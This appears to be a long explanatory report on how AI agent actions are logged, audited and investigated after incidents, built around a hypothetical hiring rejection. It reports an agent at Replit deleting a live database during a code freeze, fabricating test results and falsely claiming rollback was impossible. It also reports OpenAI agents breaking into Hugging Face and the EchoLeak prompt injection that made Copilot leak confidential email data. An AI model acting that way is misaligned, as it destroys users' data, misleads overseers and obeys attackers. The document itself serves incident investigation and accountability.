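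Remote attestation is a way to check whether the program that wrote the record was the one the vendor says it was. In the IETF's Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) framework, the recording machine produces signed evidence of the software it is running, and a verifier compares this evidence with known good values. If an engineer had installed a modified recorder that drops certain phrases, the evidence would not match. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest recording when such evidence is unavailable, because its absence also matters to an auditor.

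### Who runs the recorder

An agent that can write to its own log may also be able to damage it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence of the takeover. Errors by the recording software are just as serious. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports an experiment in which Dai and colleagues inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A log kept outside the harness flagged all 28, but a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none, because a hash chain protects whatever the harness writes, whether or not it is true.

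The recorder should therefore run as a separate program with its own credentials, and the agent should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. *Double Agents* (Browne, Capel and colleagues, 2026), a paper for European data protection officers, goes further and proposes a compliance agent that checks every action before it happens and keeps its own log. This compliance agent would not need cooperation from the agents it supervises.

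A separate recorder is still not independent of the vendor if the same company runs both the recorder and the agents. The separation protects the company against a hijacked agent, and perhaps against a single dishonest engineer, but it does not protect outsiders against the company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations. That is sensible because nobody else sees all the messages, but the operator is also the company that the record is most likely to embarrass.

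Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend either using an independent recorder or registering records promptly with an outside transparency service. The vendor could more cheaply email the employer the latest hash every hour. The employer would learn nothing about other customers, and the vendor could no longer rewrite last month's log unnoticed. The vendor could still falsify entries made since the last email, but sending hashes more often would reduce the number it could change.

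### What an intact log can leave out

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. The issuer may have made a false statement, or registered some statements and withheld others. If the vendor's harness had recorded the orchestrator's instruction as "score for experience", a hash chain would have kept those words unaltered, but the entry would still have been useless to the investigator.

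Zhao proves that cryptography applied to a vendor's own log can't establish that the log is complete. The same log, with the same signatures, hashes and receipts, could come from a month in which the vendor recorded every instruction the orchestrator sent, or from one in which the orchestrator sent one more that the vendor never recorded. A test that reads only this log must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't reliably tell them apart. Testing for completeness requires a record that the vendor doesn't write.

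### Comparing the agents' log with the tools' records

Auditors call this comparison reconciliation. Suppose the employer hosts the applicant database, which shows 360 rejections for the vacancy, while the vendor's log shows 352. Someone then has to explain the other eight. The scoring subagent may have reached the database by a route that the vendor doesn't log, the log may have lost entries, or a person may have used the same account. Auditors should also look for rejections that appear in the log but not in the database, because the call may have failed or the log entry may be false.

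One confirmed unlogged rejection disproves the claim "we log every rejection", but supporting the claim requires matching every rejection to a log entry. Zhao adds that some cases should stay undecided. In Zhao's invented example, a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log shows three. People also use the account, so the records don't establish that the agent sent the unlogged email.

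*Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, sets out a reconciliation procedure that compares a database's own activity counters with the signed receipts from the gateway through which agents are supposed to reach the database. Several of its rules address mistakes that are easy to make.

- One request can produce several database operations, so the two totals need not agree. The comparison asks whether a receipt covers each part of the database that was active.
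- The clocks may differ. In one test, a receipt dated three seconds too early made properly logged activity look as if it had bypassed the gateway. The draft now classes such cases as indeterminate.
- If a counter goes backwards, someone has reset or altered it, and the whole period fails.
- The operator may exclude routine maintenance from the comparison, but must declare the rule in advance and report how many items it removed.

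Doğru reports only one implementation, an open-source gateway that has run at a single site since July 2026, and concedes that the method is much weaker when one company runs both the gateway and the database. Doğru also notes that if someone cuts off the end of a log, the rest still passes every check. To notice the cut, an auditor needs the expected number of entries from another source.

Reconciliation covers only what reaches a tool. The orchestrator's instruction to the scoring subagent never enters the applicant database, so the employer has nothing to compare it with. The only outside party that receives the instruction is the language model's supplier, which gets it as part of the subagent's input.

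### Tracing random actions back to a person

A drill can show whether all these records work together before anyone complains.

1. Staff draw actions at random from the tools' records, across all vacancies. They might draw rejections from the database and invitations from the mail server. They shouldn't draw from the agents' log, because a missing action could never come up.
2. Someone who didn't build the system gets a fixed time, perhaps two hours, to trace each action back through the agent's run and its instructions to the person who made the request.
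3. An action fails if that person can't be named or any instruction along the way is missing.

The number of actions to draw follows from a short calculation. If 5% of all actions were untraceable, each random draw would have a 95% chance of being traceable. The chance that all 59 draws would be traceable is then

0.95^59 ≈ 0.0485, or just under 5%.

If staff trace all 59, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all its actions are untraceable. With 58 draws, the chance would be 5.1%, slightly too high. To lower the limit to 1%, the company would need 299 successful draws. If one of the 59 fails, it can say only that fewer than about 7.8% are untraceable.

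A 5% limit is quite loose. An employer that fills ten vacancies like this one each day rejects 3,600 people daily, and 5% of them is 180. The sample is also likely to miss rare faults. If the vendor's system fails to log retries, and retries account for 0.5% of actions, the chance that none of the 59 draws is a retry is 74%. The draws also have to be random across vacancies, because 59 rejections from one vacancy would test little more than a single run of the orchestrator.

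The rejection of Applicant 217 could pass this drill because it leads back to a named recruiter who did make a request, and every instruction is on file. Staff should therefore also compare the last instruction with the original request and note any condition the person never set.

### How many companies could pass

Nobody appears to have published a count of deployed agents that would pass such a drill. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier paper from Zhao's group, concludes that the default settings of publicly available agent software are not ready for an audit. It describes this as proxy evidence, and a careful vendor may well have changed the defaults. *When Agents Act Unwatched* raises a similar concern, with examples in which a tool's history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient. That omission would be a failure in the drill.

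Vendor surveys offer more precise figures but deserve less trust. In the Gravitee survey, nearly half of organisations ran their agents on shared keys, and many of those would probably fail to trace an action. But such surveys serve the vendor's interests, tend to reach people already interested in the product, and record what managers believe about their systems rather than what happens when someone tries to trace an action. The figure also counts organisations, so it doesn't show what share of agents is affected. The survey is reasonable grounds for concluding that many companies would fail, but not for estimating a percentage.

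### How much a company may keep

Investigators can't know in advance which part of a record will matter, so they want all of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies by default store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component.

By contrast, the GDPR's data minimisation principle limits personal data to what a stated purpose requires, and its storage limitation principle limits how long a company may keep that data in identifiable form. Neither principle forbids logs, but the vendor must be able to justify each kind of data it records. Security is another reason to log less, because anyone who steals a complete log gets both applicants' personal data and details of access tokens.

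In the recruitment case, the conflict between keeping a complete record and limiting the personal data held is smaller than it looks. The instruction containing "without a break" has no personal data. Nearly all the personal data is in the CVs, and an investigator mainly needs one CV, though proving a pattern of discrimination would require more.

The log also contains data about the recruiter, including the 90 seconds they spent on the shortlist. National employment law may restrict such recording. In Germany, for example, the works council has a say in introducing technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An employer that records approval times as evidence of oversight and later uses them to rank its recruiters has changed the purpose of the data and may well have broken the law.

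The vendor may object that the orchestrator's standing instructions are a trade secret. That is a fair reason not to give them to every customer, but the vendor should still keep them. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets in material they obtain, and a contract can let an independent expert read the instructions without giving the employer a copy.

Companies have four main ways to keep useful evidence without keeping everything readable.

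**Redaction** removes names and other details. Ezell and colleagues recommend it for reports that a company shares widely, with fuller logs available to investigators on request. Keeping only the redacted copy is risky because the removed details may turn out to matter. If the vendor had redacted all mention of family leave, nobody could tell why Applicant 217's experience was interrupted. Redaction also breaks a hash chain that covers the original text. The vendor can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain. Short texts need random characters added before hashing, since otherwise anyone could hash a likely word such as "rejected" and look for a match.

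Separate encryption keys let the vendor open one record without opening the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. Their design works less well for deletion because it computes each event's key from a key for the whole batch, and anyone with the batch key can recreate a deleted event key. A hiring vendor would do better to generate an unrelated random key for each applicant and destroy it when that applicant's data is due for deletion. Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR depends partly on what the remaining data reveals. Kuehlewind and Birkholz note that even a hash in a transparency log shows that something happened at a certain time.

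**Tiered retention** keeps different records for different lengths of time. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that a company extends when an incident needs investigation, and longer storage for riskier uses. A schedule for the hiring system might look like this.

| Material | Personal data | Possible period |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's instructions, software versions and hashes | Very little | Several years |
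| Scores and rejections, by application number | Some | Until the time limit for discrimination claims has passed |
| CVs and full model inputs | Most of it | Six months, the AI Act's minimum for logs, then only under a hold |
| Recruiter's approval times | About an employee | The same six months, with access limited to auditors |

Under this schedule, an applicant who complained in the seventh month would still find the instruction and the score, but not the vendor's copy of the CV. Applicants usually have their own copy.

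A **legal hold** suspends deletion once someone complains or a claim looks likely. The GDPR allows a company to keep data that it needs for legal claims, and an applicant who needs the data for a claim can ask the company to preserve it. The hold should cover only the vacancy in dispute, but it has to reach every store involved, including the separate text files, the encryption keys and the backups. Unlike the other methods, it starts only when someone realises there is a problem, so it cannot recover data already deleted under a short retention period.

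European standard-setters may not settle much of this. In CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft logging standard for the AI Act, the clauses on retention, log protection and privacy take up no more than about a page in total, so vendors should expect to write their own retention schedules.

### What the model company can still produce

The model company may have its own copy of the orchestrator's instruction, which nobody at the vendor can edit, but it may not keep that copy for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which they stored nothing by default unless the law required it. Model companies revise these terms, so an investigator needs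 the contract that applied on the day of the run rather than a current web page.

Zero data retention is good for applicants' privacy, and it doesn't stop the vendor from keeping its own logs. But it means that only the vendor's harness can hold a record of the instruction, so if the harness failed to record it, the wording is lost.

A 30-day period would have been no better for Applicant 217, who complained after seven months. The difference matters when someone notices a problem within days. The vendor then has to ask the model company immediately to preserve its copy, because a legal hold that covers only the vendor's servers would not stop that copy from expiring.

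The vendor also loses the only outside record anyone could use to check its account of the instruction. The model company's bills might still show how many tokens the vendor's system used that day, which could reveal missing calls but not altered words. The model company could fill much of this gap by returning a signed hash of each request and reply before deleting the text. The vendor would store the hash with its own copy, so an investigator could check whether the instruction on file was the one the model received.

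## Reconstructing the events after an incident

Applicant 217 complains in October 2028, seven months after the rejection, and an investigator has to collect the surviving records and work out what happened. The investigator might work for the employer or the vendor, or be an outsider they hire. The first day matters a great deal because a well-meant repair to the system can destroy evidence that would have been kept under the retention schedule.

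### The order of work

The investigator first has to stop further harm, in this case by pausing the screening of new vacancies and holding back any unsent rejection emails. Correcting the orchestrator should wait until an engineer has copied the standing instructions, the memory and the settings. If the engineer deletes a stored preference for unbroken careers before copying it, the next applicants are safer, but the investigator may never learn that the preference existed. Withdrawing the agents' credentials is usually better than switching off their servers, because a shutdown can erase unsaved data.

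The standard repair sometimes destroys evidence of what happened. Replit, a service for building software with an AI agent, lets customers return a project to an earlier checkpoint. According to product documentation quoted by the news site The Stack, this rollback discards later database changes and the "AI conversation context". A customer who rolls back to recover data the agent deleted may therefore lose the record of how the agent deleted it, unless they copy the conversation first.

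The next step is to preserve the records that each company holds. The model company may take instructions only from its customer, the vendor, so the employer's letter should ask the vendor to forward the request the same day. The letter should cover versions as well as logs. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to know the exact model and system version involved, and companies to log changes to the model's training and the software around it. Without this information, an investigator in October may try to interpret a log from March by examining software that has changed several times since.

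It can take time to find out which companies are involved in an incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. If a company keeps records for 30 days, a week's delay uses up nearly a quarter of that period.

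The investigator then merges the records into one timeline, noting who holds each one. Where the companies' clocks disagree, the parent identifiers in the trace show the order of events. The timeline should begin well before the incident, with the last changes to the software, and continue through the complaint and the repair. It should also include any explanation an agent gave of its own actions, entered at the time the agent wrote it and treated only as evidence that the agent wrote those words.

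Each gap in the timeline needs its own entry, because readers will otherwise tend to assume that nothing happened between the events on either side. The entry should also give the reason for the gap, which might be that the software never recorded the event, that a company deleted the record on schedule, or that a company has the record and won't hand it over. Scheduled deletion before the complaint is usually innocent, but deletion in the week after it needs explaining.

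Only then should the investigator list rival explanations, each with the record that would contradict it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating AI models, argues that a harmful action alone doesn't show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. When researchers have investigated alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. The phrase "without a break" looks like prejudice against parents, but the right correction depends on where the phrase came from. The last step is to test the explanations against the records and, where possible, by replaying the run.

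### Sorting the possible causes

The framework Ezell and colleagues proposed in 2025 helps at this stage because it sorts possible causes into three kinds and links each to the records investigators could use to test it.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, namely its training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions and harness. They can produce a whole class of incidents. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which thought several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have made the model flattering.

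Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the system and include the wording of the task, the tools available and the information that reached the agent. For example, a customer-service agent might give generic advice because a limit on requests kept it from opening the customer's order history.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carries out the task. It may overlook or misinterpret an input, choose a poor course of action, or execute a good choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms for observable flaws in an agent's behavior, without assuming that it thinks as a person does.

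The three explanations for Applicant 217's rejection happen to fall one under each heading.

| Kind of cause | Records that can test it | Explanation for "without a break" |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Standing instructions, harness logs, system documentation, change logs | An engineer wrote a preference for unbroken employment into the standing instructions |
| Contextual factor | The user's request, material the agent retrieved, and the tools' versions, errors and stored data | The orchestrator's memory supplied another manager's preference |
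| Cognitive error | Reasoning traces, the model's replies and actions | The model misread "five years' experience" |

Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can help test all three, as can the model's replies and actions. Ezell and colleagues accept that a reasoning trace doesn't always reflect what produced the answer, so investigators can more safely use it to suggest an explanation than to confirm one.

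More than one explanation may be true. In the framework, system and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error, which is the last cause before the harm. An investigator who finds that the model misread the request should therefore also ask why the standing instructions didn't tell the orchestrator to pass criteria on word for word.

In a system with several agents, the investigator has to repeat the analysis for each one. The altered instruction may be a cognitive error by the orchestrator, but for the scoring subagent it is a contextual factor, since the subagent received it as its task and applied it correctly. Someone who examined only the subagent would find no error. Ezell and colleagues don't work through a case like this, but they do ask for the logs of every model in a system.

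### Looking for causes and looking for someone to blame

The framework comes from methods for studying accidents in aviation and other dangerous industries. Ezell and colleagues cite the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to sort causes into four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. A pilot's mistake belongs at the last level, and the other three cover whatever made it likely.

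The version for agents keeps this idea of a chain, but its categories mostly describe the agent and what surrounds it, and none clearly covers organisation or supervision. In the recruitment case, nobody at the vendor was in charge of how the orchestrator worded criteria, and the employer let one person approve a shortlist without seeing any rejections. An investigator who uses only the framework's categories could miss both.

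Investigators find causes by asking what change would have prevented the harm, and there are usually several answers. Blame depends on who failed in a duty. Whoever designed the recruiter's approval screen may have followed every rule, yet including a sample of rejected applications on it might have prevented Applicant 217's rejection. A vendor that kept no logs may have broken the law, but the missing logs didn't cause the rejection.

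*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes prevention as the main purpose of incident analysis and the practice as still nascent in AI safety. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which implies that severe incidents are inevitable over time in complex systems. If so, disciplining one careless engineer will do little to prevent the next accident.

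Keeping the two searches apart also has a practical benefit. The people who know most about a failure are often those who would be blamed for it, and they will talk less freely if the investigator is also building a case against them. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports an argument by Chatzipanagiotis that the EU AI Act's incident reporting would work better if it followed aviation in separating reporting from liability. Although a court may later want the same logs, an engineer's candid account of a mistake is harder to replace than those records.

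### What outsiders could establish about EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's work email. An attacker could send the user an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant disclose confidential information without the user doing anything. Security researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it.

Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to the public information. For system factors, they could conclude that the software around the model had neither caught the malicious input nor blocked the disclosure. The contextual factor was a hostile message in an inbox that the assistant could read. They identified two possible cognitive errors. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised the commands as malicious and obeyed them anyway.

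Public information didn't show which of these explanations was correct. The answer affects the repair, since clearer labelling of outside text might help a model that confuses it with instructions but would do little for one that obeys it regardless. The design of the filters wasn't public either, and nobody outside Microsoft had a good description of which emails would trigger the failure. Outsiders therefore knew that Microsoft had issued a fix but couldn't judge how much risk remained.

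To investigate the incident, Ezell and colleagues wanted activity logs showing the email, the intermediate prompts and the output; the model's reasoning traces; and documentation of the defences before and after the fix. Microsoft would be the natural source for all of these. An employer investigating its hiring vendor is in much the same position, except that it may have a contract that lets it ask for such records.

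### How the Replit agent's account held up

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's agent. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, quotes the business magazine Fast Company's report that Lemkin had built the application entirely on Replit, kept its data in Replit's database and worked with the agent for nine days.

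Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted running unauthorised commands. According to SFist (2025), it called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had panicked. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data, and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible.

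The agent was right about the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the live production database.

The agent's claim about the rollback was false, as the recovery of the data showed, but Lemkin seems to have believed it at first. The Stack found documentation describing a rollback that covers database changes. Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Vanlightly, a software engineer, writes that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and ran the rollback, while Fast Company credits Replit. Both accounts agree that the data was restored, which is much better evidence that restoration was possible than anything the agent wrote on the question.

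No record could confirm an agent's statement that it panicked. A model can produce such a statement because people write similar things after accidents, and an investigator should give it no weight in determining the cause.

The published evidence consists largely of a customer's posts, the chief executive's statement and a product manual. This is normal for incidents involving AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on media reports and have no equivalent of aviation's investigators. The evidence was still good enough to show that one cause was the agent's access to a live database during development, which Ezell and colleagues would class as a contextual cause. Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback. Those repairs don't depend on knowing why the agent issued the command,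 which the public evidence doesn't explain.

### Applicant 217's rejection in eight records

In the recruitment case, suppose the employer hosts the applicant database and the vendor keeps the orchestrator's instructions for several years. But the vendor treated the orchestrator's plan as debugging output and deleted it after 30 days. The model company has deleted its copies of the text and kept only the usage data it uses for billing. All these records except the applicant database date from 1 March 2028.

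| Time | Record | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Last change to the orchestrator's standing instructions, with their full text and hash | Vendor |
| 09:00:00 | Recruiter asks for "five years' experience" | Employer |
| 09:00:02 | Orchestrator's call to the language model: exact version, 2,480 tokens in, 350 tokens out | Model company |
| 09:00:05 | Orchestrator's plan. Missing: deleted on 31 March | Vendor |
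| 09:00:06 | Orchestrator to scoring subagent: "Reject any applicant without five years' experience without a break." | Vendor |
| 09:04:31 | Database sets application 217 to "rejected"; the token identifies the recruiter, the orchestrator and the scoring subagent | Employer |
| 09:30:00 | Shortlist of 40 names appears, without the criterion | Vendor |
| 09:31:30 | Recruiter approves the shortlist | Employer |

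The investigator knows that the plan existed because the vendor's trace still contains a reference to the deleted text.

The timeline rules out the possibility that the orchestrator first scored everyone on the recruiter's own criterion, found too many suitable people and started again with a stricter rule. The orchestrator sent the strict instruction six seconds after the request, which left no time for an earlier round, because the system needed more than four minutes to reach application 217.

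An engineer's edit is also ruled out, because the standing instructions of 14 January don't mention career breaks and their hash matches the one the vendor stored with the run.

That leaves the model's own reading of the request and a preference from the orchestrator's memory. The vendor has since overwritten the memory and kept no copy, but we can estimate how much of it the orchestrator received from the model company's usage data. By the vendor's count, the standing instructions, the subagent descriptions and the recruiter's request total 2,390 tokens, while the usage data records 2,480 tokens of input. If memory is the only other thing the harness adds at this point, the orchestrator received about 90 tokens, or roughly 70 words, of stored preferences. Nobody can tell whether any of those words concerned career breaks.

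How much of this answers the questions an investigator must ask?

The record shows that the recruiter made the request on the employer's behalf, and it preserves the exact wording. It also settles the question of authority, since the token shows who was acting for whom, and the contract and settings show whether the employer let the system interpret job criteria. If the contract and settings don't cover this, the question is still settled, though the employer may not like the answer.

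The orchestrator certainly changed the criterion, because the new words appear in the instruction but not in the request. Whether those words came from memory or from the model's own reading can only be inferred from a surplus of 90 tokens, which is weak evidence.

Investigators also have to rely mostly on inference to establish who knew about the criterion. The screen didn't show it, so the recruiter probably never learned of it, although a colleague could have mentioned that the system counted career gaps against candidates. The vendor's old support messages might show whether other customers had complained.

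Part of the last question, who could have stopped it, can't be answered. It is clear from the design that the vendor's engineers could have made the system compare each instruction with the request. But the plan may also have included a step such as "ask the recruiter whether breaks count", which the system then skipped. If it did, the vendor has a faulty safeguard to repair; otherwise, the system never had a safeguard for such cases. The instruction accounts for perhaps 20 of the 350 tokens that the model produced, so the rest may have been about 250 words of planning. The vendor deleted that text, which took up about 1.3 kilobytes, and its contents can't be recovered from the other seven records.

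### Whether the company should investigate itself

The vendor could do this work fastest. Ezell and colleagues point out that companies have complete documentation of their own systems and know which tools they connected. They add that companies' methods are mostly unpublished, unstandardised and unchecked by outsiders, and that companies have poor incentives to share what they find. Here the vendor would be investigating whether its own product had treated parents unfairly, while a customer who might leave was watching.

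OpenAI and outside reviewers reported on the Hugging Face incident on the same day, which allows an unusual comparison of their accounts. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's own investigation, for which it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. OpenAI also worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

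Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had believed one or two agents were responsible until outside reviewers counted about 700. But OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network objected that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way. Fortune, which reported his remark in September, called for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

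Voluntary access has expanded since then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but did neither. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems in October. METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents. These researchers would run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

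All of this still depends on the company's consent. Even a US Senate subcommittee was refused when it invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a hearing on the incident, according to its chairman, cited in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

A background paper by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2022) describes the US National Transportation Safety Board as an independent agency that Congress has charged with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) adds that its investigators have full access to flight logs and maintenance records and can interview staff. The board can't make rules itself; the Federal Aviation Administration does that, acting on the board's findings.

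*Beyond Training* treats this separation as essential, arguing that without it operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also proposes an independent agency to look for the root causes of significant AI incidents. The national security paper prefers a single government agency that can both obtain the evidence and order changes. That might bring repairs sooner, but engineers would probably be more guarded with an investigator who could also impose new rules on their employer.

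An independent board would still need the companies' help. *National Transportation Safety Board*, an encyclopedia article, explains that manufacturers and airlines can join an investigation under the board's supervision, but only technical experts may represent them, never lawyers or insurers. The research organisation RAND warned that the resulting conflicts of interest could threaten the integrity of investigations. Boeing took part in the inquiry into the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800 and withheld a relevant study of fuel-tank vapour. An AI board could depend on companies even more, since Ezell and colleagues doubt that regulators have the technical expertise for such work.

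The number and variety of cases are a problem too. Aviation is one industry, and people generally notice a crash. METR documented 44 incidents in a single report on agents inside AI companies, and agents in ordinary businesses work in every field from hiring to mining. According to the news site StateScoop, a guide from Utah and the Aspen Institute recommends that US states adopt investigations modeled on those for air accidents, but one of its proponents thought they were still "a ways off".

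The case for a board with legal powers is strong for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where the harm affects more than one company and the company with most of the evidence also has the most to lose. Such a board would never investigate a case like Applicant 217's. For those cases, the employer could write an outside investigator into its contract with the vendor, with access to the vendor's logs and staff and the right to report without the vendor's approval. The employer should also agree a longer retention period for the plan, because no investigator could have read it after 31 March.

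## Finding which agent and which decision caused the harm

The timeline of the recruitment case shows the order of events but not which of them caused the rejection. In the last step before the harm, the scoring subagent correctly followed its instruction when it made its entry in the database. The mistake came more than four minutes earlier, when the orchestrator wrote that instruction. Plenty of employers might ask for unbroken experience, so the instruction looks wrong only when compared with the recruiter's request.

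### Decisive steps

Several things also had to go wrong together. Applicant 217 would have got through if the orchestrator had passed on the recruiter's words, if the scoring subagent had queried them, or if the recruiter had seen a sample of rejections and noticed the problem.

Researchers narrow the search by looking for a decisive step, one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it with a thought experiment. Take a failed run, replace one agent's mistaken action with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged and let the later steps adjust. If Z is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, the mistake at step t is decisive when

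Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

The formula leaves much to judgement. An investigator first has to decide whether the failure was the rejection or the missed interview. Restoring the recruiter's words would have prevented the rejection, but it might not have led to an interview, because 40 other people might still have ranked higher. The investigator also has to decide what counts as a mistake. Changing the subagent's "rejected" to "accepted" would also have saved the application, but that makes the subagent's step decisive only if the investigator thinks the subagent should have questioned its instructions.

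Choosing the earliest mistake is a convention, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different one in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If a later agent is responsible for catching an error and misses it, they treat the missed check as the decisive step. Suppose the vendor had built a checking agent and it had failed to catch "without a break". Zhang and colleagues would still attribute the failure to the orchestrator, while Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the checker. Arguably, neither answer is false, but they lead to different repairs.

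Correcting one step at a time can also miss a cause altogether. Suppose the orchestrator's memory held a preference for unbroken careers, and the model would have added the condition even without it. Removing the preference changes nothing, and neither does correcting the model's reading while the preference remains. Neither is decisive alone, so the investigator has to test the two corrections together. (Courts have their own tests of causation for such cases.)

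### How often software names the right step

Finding decisive steps by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark of its kind, from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

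Zhang and colleagues then had language models do the same work in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Reading everything at once worked best for finding the agent, and going step by step usually worked best for finding the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

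Results have improved a lot since. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards along handoffs between agents and recurring details such as numbers and names. It then gives the model the linked steps in detail and only an outline of the rest. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes a language model's internal activity as it processes the log, and trains a smaller network on that activity to pick out the faulty step.

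| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 2025 methods | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| CoLFA | Who&When | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| CoLFA | LongRCA: 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| ReCast | Who&When, automatically designed systems | Not given | 45.4% |
| ReCast | Who&When, hand-built system | Not given | 33.3% |
| ReCast | Who&When Pro | Not given | 91.4% |

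The last figure needs caution because the makers of Who&When Pro insert one known error into each run, and Jin and colleagues trained their network on other runs from the same benchmark. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that, in one part of Who&When Pro, inserting the error left no reasoning after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. A network trained on such runs may therefore learn to recognise traces of the insertion, which real failures don't have. The 46.7% figure is a better guide, though Luo and colleagues gave their model the correct answer to each Who&When task, which an investigator may not have. They withheld the answers on LongRCA.

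Accuracy in naming the right agent can also overstate a judge's skill, because there are only a few agents to choose from. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a GPT-4o judge named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built system's failures and the right step in 6.9%. A vendor that correctly blames its orchestrator but picks the wrong message may change something that was working.

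Accuracy falls again when several faults combine. *AgentSoV* (2026) reports a method whose first choice was a real fault in 89.7% of such cases, but the method found the exact set of faults in only 46.8%. When GPT-5.5 read step by step, its first choice was a real fault in 67.9% of cases and it found the exact set in 8.3%, compared with 9.0% for random guessing.

Some of the remaining error reflects disagreement among people about which agent and step were at fault. The experts who labelled Chen and colleagues' cases had initial agreement scores of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement on the step of 0.91 for shorter runs and 0.67 for longer runs that mostly involved code.

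An investigator can reasonably use these tools to decide which records to read first. Screening one vacancy takes 4,800 model calls at the rate assumed earlier, about 30 times the average number of steps in LongRCA, and nobody will read them all. But if a tool is wrong about the step more than half the time, its output isn't enough to establish who caused the harm. The tool should also run on a different model from the orchestrator's. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs, so a tool built on a similar model might also accept the orchestrator's reading, "without a break".

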